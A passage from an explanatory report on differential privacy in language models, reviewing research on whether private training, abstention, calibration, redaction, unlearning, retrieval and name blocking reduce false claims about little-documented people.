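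It shows that DP-SGD can lose far more knowledge than the definition of DP requires. At ε = 30, the formula allows a single record to raise the probability of an answer by a factor of about ten trillion, which sets no practical limit, yet the pre-trained model still needed 60 copies. The missing knowledge in this range comes from the training algorithm and the small dataset, and a better algorithm could in principle recover some of it.

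The experiment also measures only how likely the model is to give the right answer. When the model hadn't learned Zephyria's capital, it might have produced another invented city, a real one or nonsense, but the experiment doesn't record which.

### Private text about patients and families

The experiments closest to real personal data come from a different use of DP. Researchers have proposed privately fine-tuning a model on records that hospitals and social services can't share, then sharing the artificial records it writes. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, tested five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters on three collections of text. One contains interviews in which people describe the illness or cause of death of a deceased person they knew. The others contain posts about mental health and summaries of books.

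Text became much shorter under strict privacy. One model, Bloom, wrote interviews averaging 184 tokens without DP and 31 at ε = 1. In the three models that Çano and Habernal discuss in detail, length fell by 44% to 83%. They give the smallest reduction as 77%, but that figure is relative to the shorter text. Grammatical correctness fell by 8% to 40%, and the variety of word pairs by 9% to 29%.

Shorter text has room for fewer claims, true or false. If a private model wrote only a sixth as much about Osterwold, it could make fewer false statements about her even if a larger share of its statements were false. Ramesh and colleagues found that private articles were only 5% to 11% shorter. Çano and Habernal noticed occasional hallucinated sentences that didn't fit their context, but did not measure factual accuracy.

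Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues (2024) studied hospital and child-protection notes in *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*. They tested artificial hospital notes by training a classifier on them, then using it to assign diagnoses to real notes. For the ten most common diagnoses, a score that weights each diagnosis equally was 0.67 after training on real notes, 0.61 with artificial notes written without DP, and 0.40 with artificial notes written with DP at ε = 8. When common diagnoses counted for more, the corresponding scores were 0.70, 0.66 and 0.54. The larger loss under equal weighting suggests that DP reduced performance most on the rarer diagnoses, as Feldman's theory would predict.

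They also tested whether the artificial notes could teach a model to identify which words refer to the same person or thing, for example whom "she" means. On hospital notes, the score was 0.443 without DP and 0.438 at ε = 8, while real notes with the same kind of automatic labels gave 0.552. Most of the drop from 0.552 came from using artificial text, and privacy added only 0.005. This is an indirect sign that private models can still distinguish the people in a story, even when they lose details about them.

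*Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) reports better results for a method that builds private clinical notes around lists of medical terms. It also evaluates the notes by how closely they resemble real ones and how useful they are for predicting diagnosis codes. The artificial patients are meant to be fictional, so nobody checks whether the statements are true of real ones. If a training note says that a patient has asthma, an artificial note that gives a similar patient diabetes may still be good data. The same statement would be a fabricated claim if a chatbot made it about a named person.

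*PEARL*, a paper on models that look up documents before answering, links hallucination under DP to conflicts in a model's internal knowledge. However, it applies DP when the model answers rather than during training. No one seems to have repeated the Wikipedia experiments or run a similar test on biographies.

The topics that Ramesh and colleagues chose include at least eight people, among them DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and the physicist Riccardo D'Auria. The paper gives no separate scores for them, and people with their own Wikipedia articles are far better documented than a choir treasurer. The models also had no good way to decline to answer. None of them was a chatbot, each prompt was an article title, and the expected response was always an article, even if the model had learned nothing about the subject.

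## Can a privately trained model learn to say it does not know?

A privately trained model would contain little information about Henrike Osterwold, but if it usually abstained when it lacked information, as the most cautious current chatbots do, it would produce few false claims about her. Abstention is also compatible with differential privacy, because a developer can add it after private training as post-processing.

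Abstaining on the right questions is difficult. A model needs some signal that separates what it has learned from what it hasn't, and private training may damage that signal.

### Which methods cost no privacy

The simplest method is to set a confidence threshold, such as 90%, below which the model doesn't answer. Another is to fine-tune the model on public examples in which the right reply is "I don't know". The developer can quiz the private model to find out what it doesn't know, provided the reference answers come from public sources. Checking its replies against the private training data would use that data again and add to the privacy loss.

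Some other methods are harder to use under DP. In *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) examined classifiers that can abstain. One popular technique trains several models separately and abstains when their average confidence is low. Every training run uses the private data, so each of M models gets a privacy budget of only about ε/√M. With five models and a total ε of 1, each gets about 0.45. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) also tried training each model on a separate part of the data. This avoids dividing the budget, but each model has less data to learn from, and the results were even worse.

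Another technique needs only one private training run. It compares checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. This comparison is post-processing, so it uses no extra privacy budget. The method adds up earlier checkpoints' disagreements with the final answer, giving later disagreements more weight. With the settings that Rabanser and colleagues used, a disagreement halfway through training counts one eighth as much as one at the very end. If the total is too high, the model abstains.

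The disagreement score should catch answers that changed during training, but it would probably miss stable mistakes. If every checkpoint calls Osterwold a lawyer because a lawyer has a similar name, the score is zero and the model gives the false answer.

### Confidence in the wrong answer

Rabanser and colleagues built an artificial example to show how privacy can interfere with a threshold. They generated 1,000 points of one class, clustered around the origin, and a single outlier of another class about ten units away. They then fitted logistic regression, which separates two classes with a straight line and becomes more confident the further a point lies from that line.

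Without DP, the model classified the outlier correctly. At ε = 7, 3 and 1, it misclassified the outlier, and its confidence in the wrong label grew as ε shrank. A private model can't move its decision boundary much to fit one record, so the outlier ends up far on the majority's side. A confidence threshold would then fail to filter out the wrong answer.

Osterwold is an outlier of this kind if the model treats her as one more lawyer. Logistic regression cannot detect that a point is unlike anything in its training data. It assigns one of two labels, with more confidence the farther the point is from the line between them. A language model might have a better signal, so the example shows a possible failure rather than a likely one.

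Zhang and colleagues, in their 2022 study of calibration, found overconfidence in more realistic models too. One might expect DP to improve calibration, since it prevents a model from memorizing its training examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to classify text at ε = 8, and measured the expected calibration error. This groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. The last column shows the error after a correction called Platt scaling:

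| Task | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 8, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.070 | 0.166 | 0.049 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 0.028 | 0.149 | 0.031 |
| Are two questions equivalent? (QQP) | 0.089 | 0.130 | 0.067 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 0.043 | 0.105 | 0.020 |

On QNLI, the private model was right 85.0% of the time. If its confidence was consistently too high, it averaged about 99.9%. In that case, a rule to answer only when confidence was above 90% would have withheld almost no answers.

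Zhang and colleagues traced the problem mainly to clipping. In a small artificial task, raising the clipping limit while keeping ε fixed improved calibration a lot and barely changed accuracy. On MNLI the same change helped slightly. Training with noise but no clipping greatly reduced the calibration error and raised accuracy, but it gives no DP guarantee because one unusual example could have an unlimited effect on the model.

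A simplified calculation illustrates how clipping can cause overconfidence. Suppose that a model can't tell a group of cases apart, and that 90% of them have the same label. Let p be the probability that the model gives to that label. Each typical case pulls p up with a force of 1 − p, and each exception pulls it down with a force of p. Ordinary training settles where the two balance:

0.9 × (1 − p) = 0.1 × p

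This gives p = 0.9, which is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose that clipping caps every pull at 0.1. The exceptions hit the cap, so the balance becomes

0.9 × (1 − p) = 0.1 × 0.1

and p rises to about 0.989. The model is now 99% confident in answers that are right 90% of the time, because clipping has weakened the cases that contradict it.

Lower accuracy doesn't explain the gap in calibration. When Zhang and colleagues stopped training a non-private model early, so that its accuracy came within 1% of the private model's, it was still much better calibrated. Overfitting doesn't explain the gap either, since the private models were about as badly calibrated on their training data as on new data.

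### Recalibration helps, up to a point

The overconfidence is fairly easy to reduce on average. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a fixed number before turning them into probabilities, and Platt scaling also learns an offset for each label. Zhang and colleagues set aside about 10% of the private data and fitted these corrections to it with DP-SGD. Because no record is used for both training and correction, the whole procedure has the same ε as training alone. Across seven text and image tasks, the calibration error fell 3.1-fold on average, with little loss of accuracy.

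Platt scaling works less well on unfamiliar material. The model trained on MNLI was right only 52% of the time on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat common shortcuts. Scaling lowered its calibration error on HANS from 0.48 to 0.35, compared with 0.27 for the non-private model. Questions about obscure people may well differ from a developer's held-out data in the same way.

A more basic limitation is that recalibration can leave a model's answers in the same order of confidence. Rabanser proves that a correction that preserves this order can't improve the trade-off between how many questions a model answers and how many of those it gets right. With two labels, for example, a temperature of 2 turns a confidence of 99% into 91% and a confidence of 95% into 81%. If the first answer is false and the second is true, no threshold can withhold the false one and keep the true one. Recalibration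 does still give a developer who sets the threshold at 90% roughly the reliability they intended.

Newer research on recalibrating language models mostly concerns models trained without DP. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes calibration in predicting the next token from calibration in answering questions. It describes language models as fairly well calibrated in both senses after pretraining, but says reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can undo this. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024), Xie, Chen and colleagues predicted a separate temperature for each token and improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods. A developer could use public data to fit such a correction to a private model without weakening its privacy guarantee.

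The review *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that temperature scaling can also help set thresholds for abstention. But temperature scaling alone can't make a model produce "I don't know". *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that changing the temperature only sharpens or flattens a model's existing probability distribution. If "I don't know" ranks far below a list of invented dates, it will still rank below them afterward, and the developer needs either fine-tuning or a separate rule that replaces uncertain answers.

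### How many answers must a private model withhold?

Rabanser and colleagues measured the cost of abstention in image classifiers. They let each private model abstain until its accuracy on the remaining images matched that of a non-private model answering everything. The table shows the share of images that the private model could still answer, using the checkpoint method, which was the best overall:

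| Images | ε = 7 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 93% | 83% | 30% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 86% | 84% | 73% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 78% | 72% | 59% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 26% | 20% | 4% |

Abstention can therefore restore the accuracy that privacy removes, but sometimes only if the model answers hardly anything. The figures for CIFAR-10 are probably too pessimistic for a well-designed system. Rabanser and colleagues used batches of only 128 images, which leaves a lot of noise in each update. Zhang and colleagues started from a network already trained on other images and lost only 3.5 points of accuracy on the same dataset at ε = 8.

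Part of the loss comes from lower accuracy, since a model that has learned less gives fewer right answers. To separate this from damage to the model's confidence, Rabanser and colleagues compared each model with an ideal one of the same overall accuracy. The ideal model answers every question it would get right before any it would get wrong. If its overall accuracy is a and it answers a share c of the questions, its accuracy on those is 100% when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger.

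This ideal is also useful for judging language models. On TriviaQA, VaultGemma scored 11.2% and Gemma 3 scored 39.8%. Even if VaultGemma could identify all its wrong answers, it could answer at most 28% of the questions (11.2/39.8) while matching Gemma 3's accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the checkpoint method fell short of the ideal by an average of about 1 percentage point without DP and 15 points at ε = 1. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that privacy harms abstention beyond its effect on accuracy. But this measure doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. A model with accuracy a that abstains at random falls short of its ideal by an average of a × ln(1/a), which is about 5 points at 95% accuracy and 35 points at 50%. The shortfall can therefore grow as accuracy falls, even if the quality of the model's confidence stays the same. Rabanser acknowledges that such comparisons become loose when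 accuracy is low.

A test on rare classes gives better evidence of real damage. Rabanser and colleagues removed up to 99% of the images in one class of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, then ranked the test images from the model's most confident prediction to its least. Without DP, images of the rare class came near the end of the ranking, with correct predictions ahead of wrong ones, as a confidence threshold requires. As ε fell, images of the rare class spread across the whole ranking, and when the class was very rare, wrong predictions often ranked above correct ones. A threshold applied to such a model would tend to withhold correct answers and release wrong ones.

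### Overconfident or too uncertain?

These results seem to conflict with those of Ramesh and colleagues, who found that private training flattened text generators' next-token predictions. A flat prediction looks like low confidence, which would make it easier for a model to abstain, whereas the classifiers were overconfident.

The two findings are compatible, partly because they measure different things. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence in one answer from its uncertainty, which is how widely its predictions are spread over all possible answers. Calibration compares confidence with how often the answer is right. Suppose a non-private model gives "treasurer" an 80% probability and is right in 80% of such cases, while a private model gives "lawyer" 30%, spreads the rest over dozens of occupations, and is right in 5%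 of such cases. The private model's predictions are more spread out, but it is also overconfident, because it gives its answer a 30% probability and is right only 5% of the time.

Ramesh and colleagues measured only the spread, so their results don't show whether the private models were overconfident. They attribute the flattening to noise, but their GPT-J runs used clipping and noise together. Fine-tuning a language model once with clipping alone and once with noise alone would show which flattens its predictions.

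The tasks also differed in how much there was to learn. A classifier sees thousands of examples of each label, and the private RoBERTa models learned their tasks well, with accuracies of 83–89%. When a model learns this well, clipping can push its confidence too high. The private GPT-J models had mostly failed to learn the new Wikipedia articles, so there was little to make their predictions sharper. A private language model might then be overconfident about common patterns, such as the usual job of someone with a given background, and uncertain about exact dates. This could plausibly reconcile the results, but it needs a direct test.

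Perplexity, another signal of confidence, looks unpromising in the Wikipedia experiments. It is low when a text is easy for a model to predict. Ramesh and colleagues found that low perplexity did not go with high FactScores. The private models' articles often had lower perplexity than the non-private model's, despite containing a smaller share of supported claims. Withholding the least predictable texts would therefore do little to remove the false ones.

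Consistency is another common signal. The usual method is to ask a model the same question several times and abstain if its answers differ. The groups of similar claims that Ramesh and colleagues counted show what would happen if a developer kept only those that recurred across articles on a topic:

| Topics and model | Supported, all groups | Supported, recurring groups |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no DP | 38% | 33% |
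| AI, ε = 8 | 34% | 25% |
| Science, no DP | 55% | 56% |
| Science, ε = 8 | 52% | 47% |

Keeping only the consistent claims would have made the private model's text less accurate. It would also have lowered accuracy for the task-tuned model, which was trained without DP, from 32% to 26% on AI topics and from 53% to 47% on science, so DP noise is probably not the cause.

This is only indirect evidence about chatbots. The models were writing whole articles at a low temperature, which encourages repetition, and some unsupported claims were true. A direct question with a single answer might give a clearer signal. A model that hasn't learned Osterwold's birthday should give different dates on different attempts, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Adam Kalai's. Asking for her occupation is less reliable, because a name can lead a model to give the same wrong job repeatedly.

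### How language models learn to decline

Developers can also directly train a model to abstain. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes a common approach in which the developer identifies questions that the model is uncertain about, replaces their correct answers with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the result. In the variant that the paper uses, the model marks its answers as "sure" or "unsure", and the developer can discard the unsure ones.

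The training examples have to match what the particular model knows. If a developer trained VaultGemma on questions that Gemma 3 can answer, many of the correct replies would be facts that VaultGemma never learned, and the training would teach it to guess. The developer would have to choose new questions by testing VaultGemma itself.

No list can include every obscure person, so the model has to apply the lesson to names it wasn't trained on. Interpretability research, which studies what the numbers inside a model represent, suggests how. In 2024, Javier Ferrando and colleagues found internal features in Google's Gemma 2 models that indicate whether the model recognizes the name of a film, city, song or sports player. When they strengthened the feature for unknown names, the chat version declined questions about familiar subjects, and when they strengthened the one for known names, it invented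 details about unfamiliar subjects. They had found these features with tools trained on the base model, so post-training probably uses an ability to recognize names that the model acquires in pretraining.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and recognizing a name suppresses them. The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write.

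If a privately trained model has the same mechanism, it should work well for Osterwold. If the model would decline to answer about a name it had never seen, a small ε largely prevents her one record from changing that. DP also limits what an outsider can infer from the refusal. In a non-private model, even slight recognition of a name could reveal that it was in the training data.

The town councillor is more exposed. Far more pages give her office phone number than her birthday, so the model may recognize her name without knowing her age. Private training could make this more common, because the model needs more repetition to learn a fact. But it may also need more repetition to recognize a name, and nobody can tell from the theory which effect is larger. VaultGemma and Gemma 2 learned from the same mixture of data, so researchers could look for the familiarity features in both and compare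 how many mentions each model needs to recognize a name.

No one seems to have published an experiment that counts a DP language model's false claims after training it to abstain. A useful test would be to give a private and a non-private model the same abstention training, ask both about people mentioned different numbers of times in the training data, and count the false answers they give and the correct answers they withhold.

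The withheld answers needn't be a large loss, as OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini suggests. But equally good abstention doesn't make two models equally reliable if one knows much less. Suppose VaultGemma and Gemma 3 both learned to abstain on 90% of the TriviaQA questions they would get wrong, and both mistakenly withheld 20% of the answers they would get right:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right answers withheld | Share of given answers that are right |
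|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 31.8% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 84% |
| VaultGemma | 9.0% | 8.9% | 2.2% | 50% |

Abstention would cut VaultGemma's false answers from 89% of all questions to 9%. That would be a large improvement for the people it might describe falsely, but half of the answers it still gave would be false. To match Gemma 3's reliability while withholding the same share of correct answers, VaultGemma would have to abstain on about 98% of the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

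## Do redaction, unlearning or retrieval avoid the problem?

DP-SGD treats a phone number and a recipe alike, so a privately trained model loses ordinary knowledge along with personal data. Redaction, unlearning and retrieval target only the personal data. Redaction removes it before training, unlearning makes a trained model forget it, and retrieval keeps it in a separate store that the model searches when someone asks. A model without facts about Henrike Osterwold may still make some up, so preventing fabrication also depends on how the model responds when it lacks the answer.

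### Redacting and filtering the training data

Developers redact a text by using software to mark names, dates, addresses and similar details, then deleting them or replacing them with placeholders. The choir's page would then read "____ looks after the choir's money". A model can learn from this that choirs have treasurers, but not that Osterwold is one. If someone asks about her, it gives its baseline answer.

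Redaction is standard industry practice, according to Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2026) in *DP-FUSION*, but it comes with no mathematical guarantee. They note that the remaining words can give information away, as when a pronoun reveals someone's gender. In a small village, "retired piano teacher" might be enough to identify Osterwold. Heavier redaction removes some of these clues but makes the text less useful.

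Some systems replace real names with invented ones so that the text still reads naturally, but this can create false claims. If the altered page lists "Marianne Felder" as treasurer, a model trained on it learns something false about any real Marianne Felder. Leaving the name blank avoids this. *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* (2025) generates entirely new texts from fictional details and blocks sensitive words found in the private examples. It protects privacy at least as well as the de-identification system it relies on, but a name that system misses could still get through.

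Filtering removes whole documents. If a developer found and removed every page about Osterwold, the model would give exactly its baseline answer, which DP only approximates. But a filter could miss pages that refer to her only as "our treasurer", and it can also remove the wrong pages. A rule against pages with phone numbers might delete the choir's accurate page and keep a forum post that confuses her with a lawyer.

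Deduplication, which removes repeated copies of a text, mainly prevents word-for-word recall. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that language models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy. Deduplication doesn't help a person who appears on only one page, and it misses details that recur in different texts, such as the signature that Hu and colleagues found in 925 distinct Enron emails. It could also increase fabrication by reducing repeated facts to a single appearance in the training data.

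### Skipping tokens during training

In 2024, Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues proposed the goldfish loss, which leaves out about one token in four when computing the model's error. The preceding words determine which tokens it skips, so identical copies of a passage always have the same gaps. When the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess the missing tokens, and a wrong guess usually leads it away from the original. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 100 Wikipedia articles in 100 passes. It could reproduce 84 of them word for word after ordinary training and none after training with the goldfish loss.

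These guesses are a problem when the passage is about a person. Suppose the choir's page says that Osterwold was born on 14 March 1951. If the day, month and year are one token each, training has a 42% chance (0.75³) of skipping none of them, in which case the model can learn the whole date. If training skips only the day, the model can learn "March 1951" and may then fill in a day, usually the wrong one. The method therefore does not guarantee privacy for short facts, and it can leave a false detail in an otherwise true sentence.

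### What successful forgetting means

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Retraining the model without that data would achieve this, but it is very expensive. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe a formal standard, modelled on DP, that uses ε and δ to limit how far the unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. Because it is hard to verify that a finished model meets this standard, they built a practical test.

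They had in mind a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article. To control exactly what a model had seen, they used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on them. Llama-2-7B's score rose from 0.36 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answers. The task is then to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors without forgetting the others.

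For each question about a forgotten author, the test computes a truth ratio, with probabilities adjusted for the length of the answer:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

One invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. A model that has learned this gives "romance" a much lower probability, so the ratio is low. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of a model that never saw the forgotten authors. The resulting p-value is called forget quality, and a value below 0.05 means the test distinguishes the two models. When the task was to forget two authors, none of the four standard methods reached 0.05. With more authors, some did, but the models lost much of their other ability and sometimes produced gibberish.

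*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this standard accepts false answers, because a model that never saw the data may hallucinate too. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *LUNAR*, asking for the date of a contract between two invented companies. The correct answer was 06-02-1998, but a model retrained without the contract answered 05-09-2002. A perfect unlearning method would reproduce that mistake. A company could therefore honour Osterwold's erasure request, pass the test, and still have a model that states a false birthday for her.

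### Suppressing the answer or replacing it

Some unlearning methods only suppress the true answer, while others train the model to give a particular reply instead. In their simplest forms, they minimize these quantities:

suppression: error on data to keep − error on data to forget

replacement: error on data to keep + error on "I don't know" as the answer to forgotten questions

Suppression pushes probability away from the truth without specifying where it should go. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, compared the two approaches on 200 famous people, using models that already knew about them. The table shows results for Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, averaged over 100 people whom the researchers made it forget one at a time. The scores measure overlap with the correct answer, out of 100:

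| Method | Questions about the person | Filling in blanks about the person | Questions about related facts | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.4 | 85.9 | 85.3 | 53.5 |
| Gradient ascent (suppression) | 31.6 | 39.1 | 73.6 | 52.5 |
| NPO, a more stable form of suppression | 21.0 | 33.4 | 69.9 | 41.2 |
| DPO, training on invented descriptions | 38.5 | 46.3 | 51.3 | 25.8 |
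| Training on "I do not know the answer" | 13.4 | 72.7 | 45.6 | 59.3 |

In Jin and colleagues' examples, suppression and DPO tended to replace the right answer with a wrong one, while refusal training usually produced a refusal. DPO trains a model to prefer some answers over others, and here the preferred answers were false descriptions of the person. Training the model to invent facts about one celebrity halved its trivia score. A version that changed far fewer parameters avoided this damage but removed little knowledge.

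After refusal training, the model could still fill in most of the blanks, so much of the knowledge remained. It should also still have been able to answer related questions. A model that forgets Stephen King, for example, should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film of *The Shining*. But its score on these questions fell by almost half, probably because it refused to answer many of them. Unnecessary refusals at least don't spread false claims about anyone.

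The usual measure of forgetting can give the highest score to a method that invents answers. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on TOFU. ULD, which subtracts the predictions of a small helper model trained on the data to be forgotten, had the highest forget quality, at 0.89. Asked where the invented author Evelyn Desmet was born, it answered London instead of Brussels. The paper's own method scored only 0.17, but it answered "Nobody knows," which is not literally true either but is much less likely to mislead anyone.

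The method reduces the weight the model gives to fact-bearing words when it predicts the next token. In the answers to the original questions, GPT-4, used as the judge, detected no facts that the model was meant to forget and no invented ones. With reworded questions or added noise, 5–7% of the answers contained invented facts. Some of the other answers were garbled rather than clear admissions of ignorance.

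Small changes in method can also affect whether a model fabricates. In a single example from *Confess What You Know* (2026), a reduced version of the paper's method produced a false personal detail about a fictional author, while the full version produced an answer that expressed uncertainty.

### Refusals that spread or collapse

Training a model to refuse questions about one person can make it refuse questions about others. In *Learning to Refuse*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this with 466 real people about whom Llama 3 could answer questions well. They tried to make the model forget a tenth of these people. Training it on plain "I don't know" answers also made it refuse many questions about the people it was supposed to remember.

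Refusals that include the person's name, such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about [name]", better balanced forgetting some people with remembering the rest. The best version removed 94% of the model's accuracy on the people it was supposed to forget, but also 32% of its accuracy on those it was supposed to remember. Such refusals also reveal that someone has put the person on a list. The score counts a false answer as successful forgetting, as TOFU's does.

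A refusal may also not survive a second question. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, asked models the same forgotten questions twice. The questions were about hazardous biology rather than people. One of the unlearning methods, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representation of the data to be forgotten. It removed the knowledge effectively, but the model still declined hardly any questions and sometimes invented an answer:

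| Method | Declined the first time | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63% | 26% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 61% | 45% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64% | 63% |

Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa, records the model's internal activity while it declines 20 sample questions, then trains it to enter the same state for forgotten material. When ReVa was combined with BLUR, another unlearning method, nearly all of the refusals held. With ordinary "I don't know" training, most failed. If refusals to questions about people failed in the same way, a user who asked twice for Osterwold's birthday might get an invented date the second time.

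Shen and colleagues use a similar technique. They measure the difference between the model's internal activity on the material to be forgotten and on questions it already declines, such as ones about imaginary countries. They then train the model to shift its activity by that difference. In the contract example, the model answered that it could not determine the date. Both methods rely on the model's existing ability to decline, and a developer would have to check that private training hasn't weakened it.

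Models that reason step by step can also reveal a fact they were trained to forget before they refuse to answer. *R-TOFU* (2025) therefore scores the reasoning for traces of the forgotten answer. One of its methods trains a model to express uncertainty in its reasoning and end without an answer.

### Has the information really gone?

A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that passing a forgetting benchmark shows how a model behaves on one set of questions but gives little evidence about whether the information is accessible in other ways. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses behaviour and may leave traces that a determined attacker could recover.

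Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this with facts about US senators and Harry Potter. One unlearning method they used trains a model to continue texts about the topic generically. After this training, the models correctly answered 11% of questions that named few related people or things, and 69% when the researchers reworded the questions to name more of them. Some of the added names may have served as hints, but much of the knowledge had clearly survived. After unlearning with a form of gradient ascent, the same rewording lowered correct answers from 13% to 4%.

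Medical records raise the same concern. *AMNESIA* (2026) reports that unlearned models still leaked keywords from patients' records, and that new questions could recover information about supposedly forgotten patients. It warns against treating the tested methods as compliance with a right-to-be-forgotten request. Making a model forget many patients with one disease also worsened its answers about other patients with that disease, who had not asked to be forgotten.

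### Looking people up instead

With retrieval, a system searches the web or a collection of documents when a user asks a question, then gives the model what it finds. A model that had learned nothing about Osterwold could read the choir's page, answer that she is the treasurer, and cite the page. It would be right about a fact that appears only once without having memorized it. The argument's second premise therefore fails for systems that can look things up. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* found that retrieval makes accuracy less dependent on how often a fact appears in the training data.

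Retrieval also makes correction and deletion easier. If the choir elects a new treasurer and updates its page, the next search can find the change, while a model that memorized the old page would need retraining or editing. A developer could also train the model with DP and use retrieval for facts about people. The DP guarantee would cover the training data but not the pages the system looks up, so the system could still give out someone's home address, as Grok reportedly did.

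Retrieval can introduce other errors, because the pages it finds may be wrong or out of date. If two people share a name, the model may combine one person's career with the other's criminal record. It can also misread an accurate page. In 2024, the German broadcaster SWR reported that Microsoft's Copilot had described the court reporter Martin Bernklau as a child abuser and a fraudster, apparently because it confused him with the defendants in cases he covered. A link to a real article can make such a mistake look well supported. Search summaries have led to lawsuits.

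In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists checked about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. The assistants are no longer current, and the questions were not about private people, but the study shows that access to sources does not guarantee an accurate answer.

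Retrieval can leak personal information when the documents it searches are private, such as a hospital's records. In 2024, Shenglai Zeng and colleagues wrote prompts that made retrieval systems repeat private emails and medical conversations. They also found that retrieval made the models less likely to reveal their own training data. Moving personal facts out of a model and into a document store can therefore shift the risk to the store, where a developer can at least restrict who has access to each document.

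### Adding differential privacy when the model answers

DP can also limit how much a private document influences a reply. Thareja and colleagues describe an earlier technique, DP-decoding, that mixes the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over its vocabulary. If the uniform part makes up a tenth of the mixture, about one token in ten is random, and only about 12% of 20-token sentences would contain no random token. This noise can therefore create errors even when the model has the right document.

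*PEARL*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that applying DP alone at this stage significantly increases hallucination. It links hallucination to a measure of internal conflict called the confidence gap, which also correlates with the exposure of personal data. Its method uses the gap to divide the privacy budget unevenly across words and sentences, concentrating protection on personal details. It also redacts sensitive content and rewrites unreliable sentences. The method reduced hallucination while keeping the privacy guarantee, which suggests that much of the increase came from how the standard methods apply DP.

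DP-Fusion, the method that Thareja and colleagues propose, replaces the uniform distribution with a more sensible alternative. Software first marks the sensitive words in a document. The model then predicts each next token twice, once with those words visible and once with blanks in their place, and the method mixes the two predictions:

P(mixed) = λ × P(with sensitive words) + (1 − λ) × P(with blanks)

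It chooses the largest λ that keeps the mixture within a set distance of the prediction made with blanks. At ε = 0, λ is zero and the sensitive words have no influence. If there are several kinds of sensitive word, such as names and dates, the method treats each kind separately and averages the results. Thareja and colleagues report that the method's text has one sixth the perplexity of text from related methods.

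In one example, a court document gives the exact date a trial began, and the private paraphrase says only that it started "on a certain date". The result is vague rather than false, probably because the blanks signal that something is missing. A model that never saw a document has no such signal. However, the guarantee covers only the words the software marks as sensitive.

Each answer drawn directly from a private store also uses up some of the privacy budget. Thareja and colleagues avoid this by making one private paraphrase of each document and using only the paraphrases afterwards. Answering from the paraphrases is post-processing, so it uses no more of the budget.

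### Blocking names

A developer can also stop a chatbot from producing certain names. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Ars Technica reported the same problem with several other names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier made false accusations against both men. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and the company removed that block.

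Such a filter reliably prevents a false sentence that contains the exact name. It does not remove anything from the model, and a user may be able to get around it with a description such as "the mayor who reported the bribery". It also blocks true statements and affects everyone else with the same name. A teacher with a David Mayer in the class could not have used ChatGPT to write a class list. Filtering a rare name like Henrike Osterwold would affect few other people, but filtering a common one could affect thousands.

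The table compares these methods.

| Method | Privacy guarantee | Risk of false claims | Loss of useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | None | That of the baseline answer, higher with substitute names | Personal details |
| Filtering documents | Full for removed pages, if no other page repeats the facts | That of the baseline answer | Everything on the removed pages |
| Deduplication | None | Little change for people with one page | Small |
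| Skipping tokens | None | False details in true sentences | Probably small |
| Unlearning by suppression | None for the methods tested | High | Some related facts |
| Unlearning by refusal | None, and knowledge often remains | Low if refusals hold | Answers about other people |
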